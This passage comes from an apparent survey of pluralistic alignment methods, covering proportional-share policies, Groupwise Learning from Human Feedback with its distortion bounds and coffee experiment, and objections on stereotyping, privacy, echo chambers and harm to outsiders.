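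The system can use the finished policies to serve any of Sorensen's three aims. It can show all their responses side by side, let the user pick a policy, or choose one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues recommend random choice for creative work, where variety is useful. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but warn that neutral wording can itself be biased.

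### Giving each favourite its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want a single policy that gives each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. They start from a near-tie in which slightly more than half the population prefers one of two answers. Nash learning always gives the slightly more popular answer, as does standard RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting policy. (With a typical penalty, RLHF would give both answers about equally often in such a close case.)

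With more than two answers, pairwise choices don't reveal how many people rank each answer first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed the answer's worst result in any pairwise contest. If $u_i$ is that worst result for answer $i$, the method sets

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the streets example, suppose everyone always chooses the answer they score higher. The worst pairwise results are 60% for broad expansion, 40% for exemptions and 40% for current access, so the policy gives these answers 43%, 29% and 29% of the time. But 60% of people rank broad expansion first and 40% rank current access first. If an answer's proper share is the percentage of people who rank it first, each of these two gets about 71% of its proper share. The rest goes to exemptions, which nobody ranks first, because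 pairwise data can't rule out that exemptions are somebody's favourite. With $M$ answers, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every favourite more than $2/M$ of its proper share in all populations.

Proportional shares conflict with majority rule, under which a majority winner should get everything. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually moves the policy toward the answer with the highest $u_i$. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its proper share. With the setting at the other extreme, the policy won 78% of the time but never chose some people's favourite film. Standard RLHF and Nash learning gave results similar to those at this extreme.

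The proportional approach also reduces how much a group gains by misreporting its preferences. When one group of film fans did this, its favourite's share rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a nearly proportional version of the method.

The language-model results are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences among ten colours. The worst-served colour got only 9% of its proper share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation. On questions where simulated users wanted different styles, the figures were 50% and 38% respectively.

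Whether the randomness is desirable depends on the question. Someone who asks for a film recommendation might enjoy a minority favourite, but a person asking whether two medicines are safe to combine should not get the minority's answer one time in ten.

### Different policies for overlapping groups

If the assistant knows something about its users, it can use a different policy for each group. Park and colleagues analyse two forms of this from earlier sections: personal weights on shared features, and a separate model for each cluster of people.

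Using group models to decide how one system should behave is harder because people belong to several groups at once. A user might be a nurse, over 50 and a parent. Separate policies for nurses and parents don't determine how the system should respond to a nurse who is also a parent, and most combinations of attributes have too little data for a policy of their own. Brodkey and colleagues address this problem with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF).

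They measure success by distortion. Suppose each person's benefit, or utility, from a response lies between 0 and 1. A group's distortion is

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best fixed policy for the group}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy for the group}},$$

where a fixed policy treats everyone in the group alike. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of what its best fixed policy would give.

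The street scores, divided by 10, can serve as utilities. If the assistant always recommends broad expansion, as Nash learning would, the distortion for the whole population is 4.2/3.6, or 1.17. For group 2 alone it is infinite, because the group gets 0 instead of 0.9. If each group got its own favourite answer, the distortion for the whole population would be 0.58. A value below 1 is possible because the benchmark, unlike the policy, must treat everyone the same.

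#### The limiting factor

Let $\beta$ measure how consistently people choose the response that benefits them more. A person with utilities $u$ and $v$ for two responses chooses the first with probability $\sigma(\beta(u-v))$. GLHF searches for a policy that no fixed policy beats on average in any group. Deriving the guarantee then takes three steps.

1. For any two utilities between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma(\beta(u-v))-1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,u-\big(2\sigma(\beta)-1\big)v.$$

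The left side is the margin by which the person tends to choose the first response.

2. Let $u$ be the utility of the learned policy's response and $v$ that of the best fixed policy's response. The learned policy doesn't lose on average, so the left side averages at least zero across the group, and so does the right side.

3. Rearranging the averages shows that the group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}.$$

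This limiting factor is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. It rises with $\beta$ because very consistent choices show which response a person prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. Nash learning has the same limit for the population as a whole, and no method that gets one anonymous comparison from each person can improve on it in the worst case. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, when $\beta$ is high, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF without a penalty is at least about $\beta$, which is roughly twice this limit.

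If a group's members share a favourite response and the policy is free to give it every time, their distortion approaches 1 as the data grow, which is well below the worst-case limit. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, that limit stays the same, so the method still depends on well-chosen groups.

#### How GLHF learns

GLHF keeps a policy and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the policies of all the user's groups, and the user compares two responses. GLHF then shifts each of those groups' policies toward responses that do well. It also raises a group's weight when its policy seems to do better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

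The number of comparisons GLHF needs grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Its guarantees also require far more data than the experiments used. According to the error formula, with four responses and six groups, GLHF would need about two million comparisons to ensure with 95% confidence that no fixed policy beats it by more than ten percentage points in a group with a tenth of the users.

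#### The coffee experiment

The main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 Americans. Brodkey and colleagues defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained each method on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to calculate distortion.

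| Method | Average distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Random choice among the four coffees | 1.12 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Under GLHF, the worst-served group got about 93% of what its best fixed policy would give, compared with 78% under Nash learning. GLHF also had the lowest distortion in each of the six groups. However, choosing a coffee at random did nearly as well as GLHF for the worst-served group. The two methods that treated everyone alike raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random choice did.

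The 1.08 in the table is unrelated to the 1.08 limit at $\beta=1$, because people in this experiment always chose the coffee they had rated higher. That corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, where the theory offers no guarantee. With noisier choices at $\beta=4$, the worst-group figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

The researchers picked the groups after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. That choice suits a method that treats groups separately. In a second test, an AI model playing 16 personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue. GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. In both tests GLHF chose from a short list of fixed options. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a language model that writes its own responses to many prompts.

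### Objections to serving groups differently

An assistant that answers according to a user's group may stereotype by exaggerating what the group wants. Suppose 20% of people with limited mobility favour broad expansion, 60% favour exemptions and 20% favour current access. An assistant that ignores mobility recommends these options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so 30% of its answers would have to change to match the group's preferences. If steering makes it recommend exemptions every time, the figure rises to 40%, because steering correctly increases the share of exemptions but overshoots.

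Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking steered answers against the judgments of real group members, and including questions on which the groups largely agree. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward models trained on people's choices are safer than telling a model to play a persona, which often produces stereotyped responses. This argument is good but incomplete, because even an accurate group model applies an average to people who may not fit it. Letting users choose a perspective reduces this problem.

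GLHF raises a privacy problem because it requires information about a user's groups each time it answers. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that assistants can infer these groups from custom instructions, settings and memory, which could reveal a user's religion or health. The literature on pluralistic systems contains little discussion of this problem. Pairwise calibration partly solves it, because training requires no annotator identities and users can pick a policy without disclosing anything else about themselves.

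An assistant that gives people the answers their group prefers may reinforce what they already think. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports calls to limit personalisation for this reason. Pairwise calibration uses few reward models, partly to avoid echo chambers, but a user who always picks the same one of eight policies still sees only one side. On contested questions, an Overton answer addresses the objection more directly because it shows everyone the main positions, whichever group they belong to.

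**Harm to outsiders.** Some responses affect people who never see them. A group of shop owners might prefer an assistant that writes fake customer reviews, and a policy that served them perfectly would harm their customers and competitors. Distortion would not measure this harm, because it includes only the utility of the people who receive the responses. GLHF keeps every group's policy within a set distance of a common starting policy. This limits how much any group can change the assistant, but it limits harmless and harmful changes equally. A developer who wants to protect outsiders has to set rules that apply to every group, and the people those rules protect should have a say in them.
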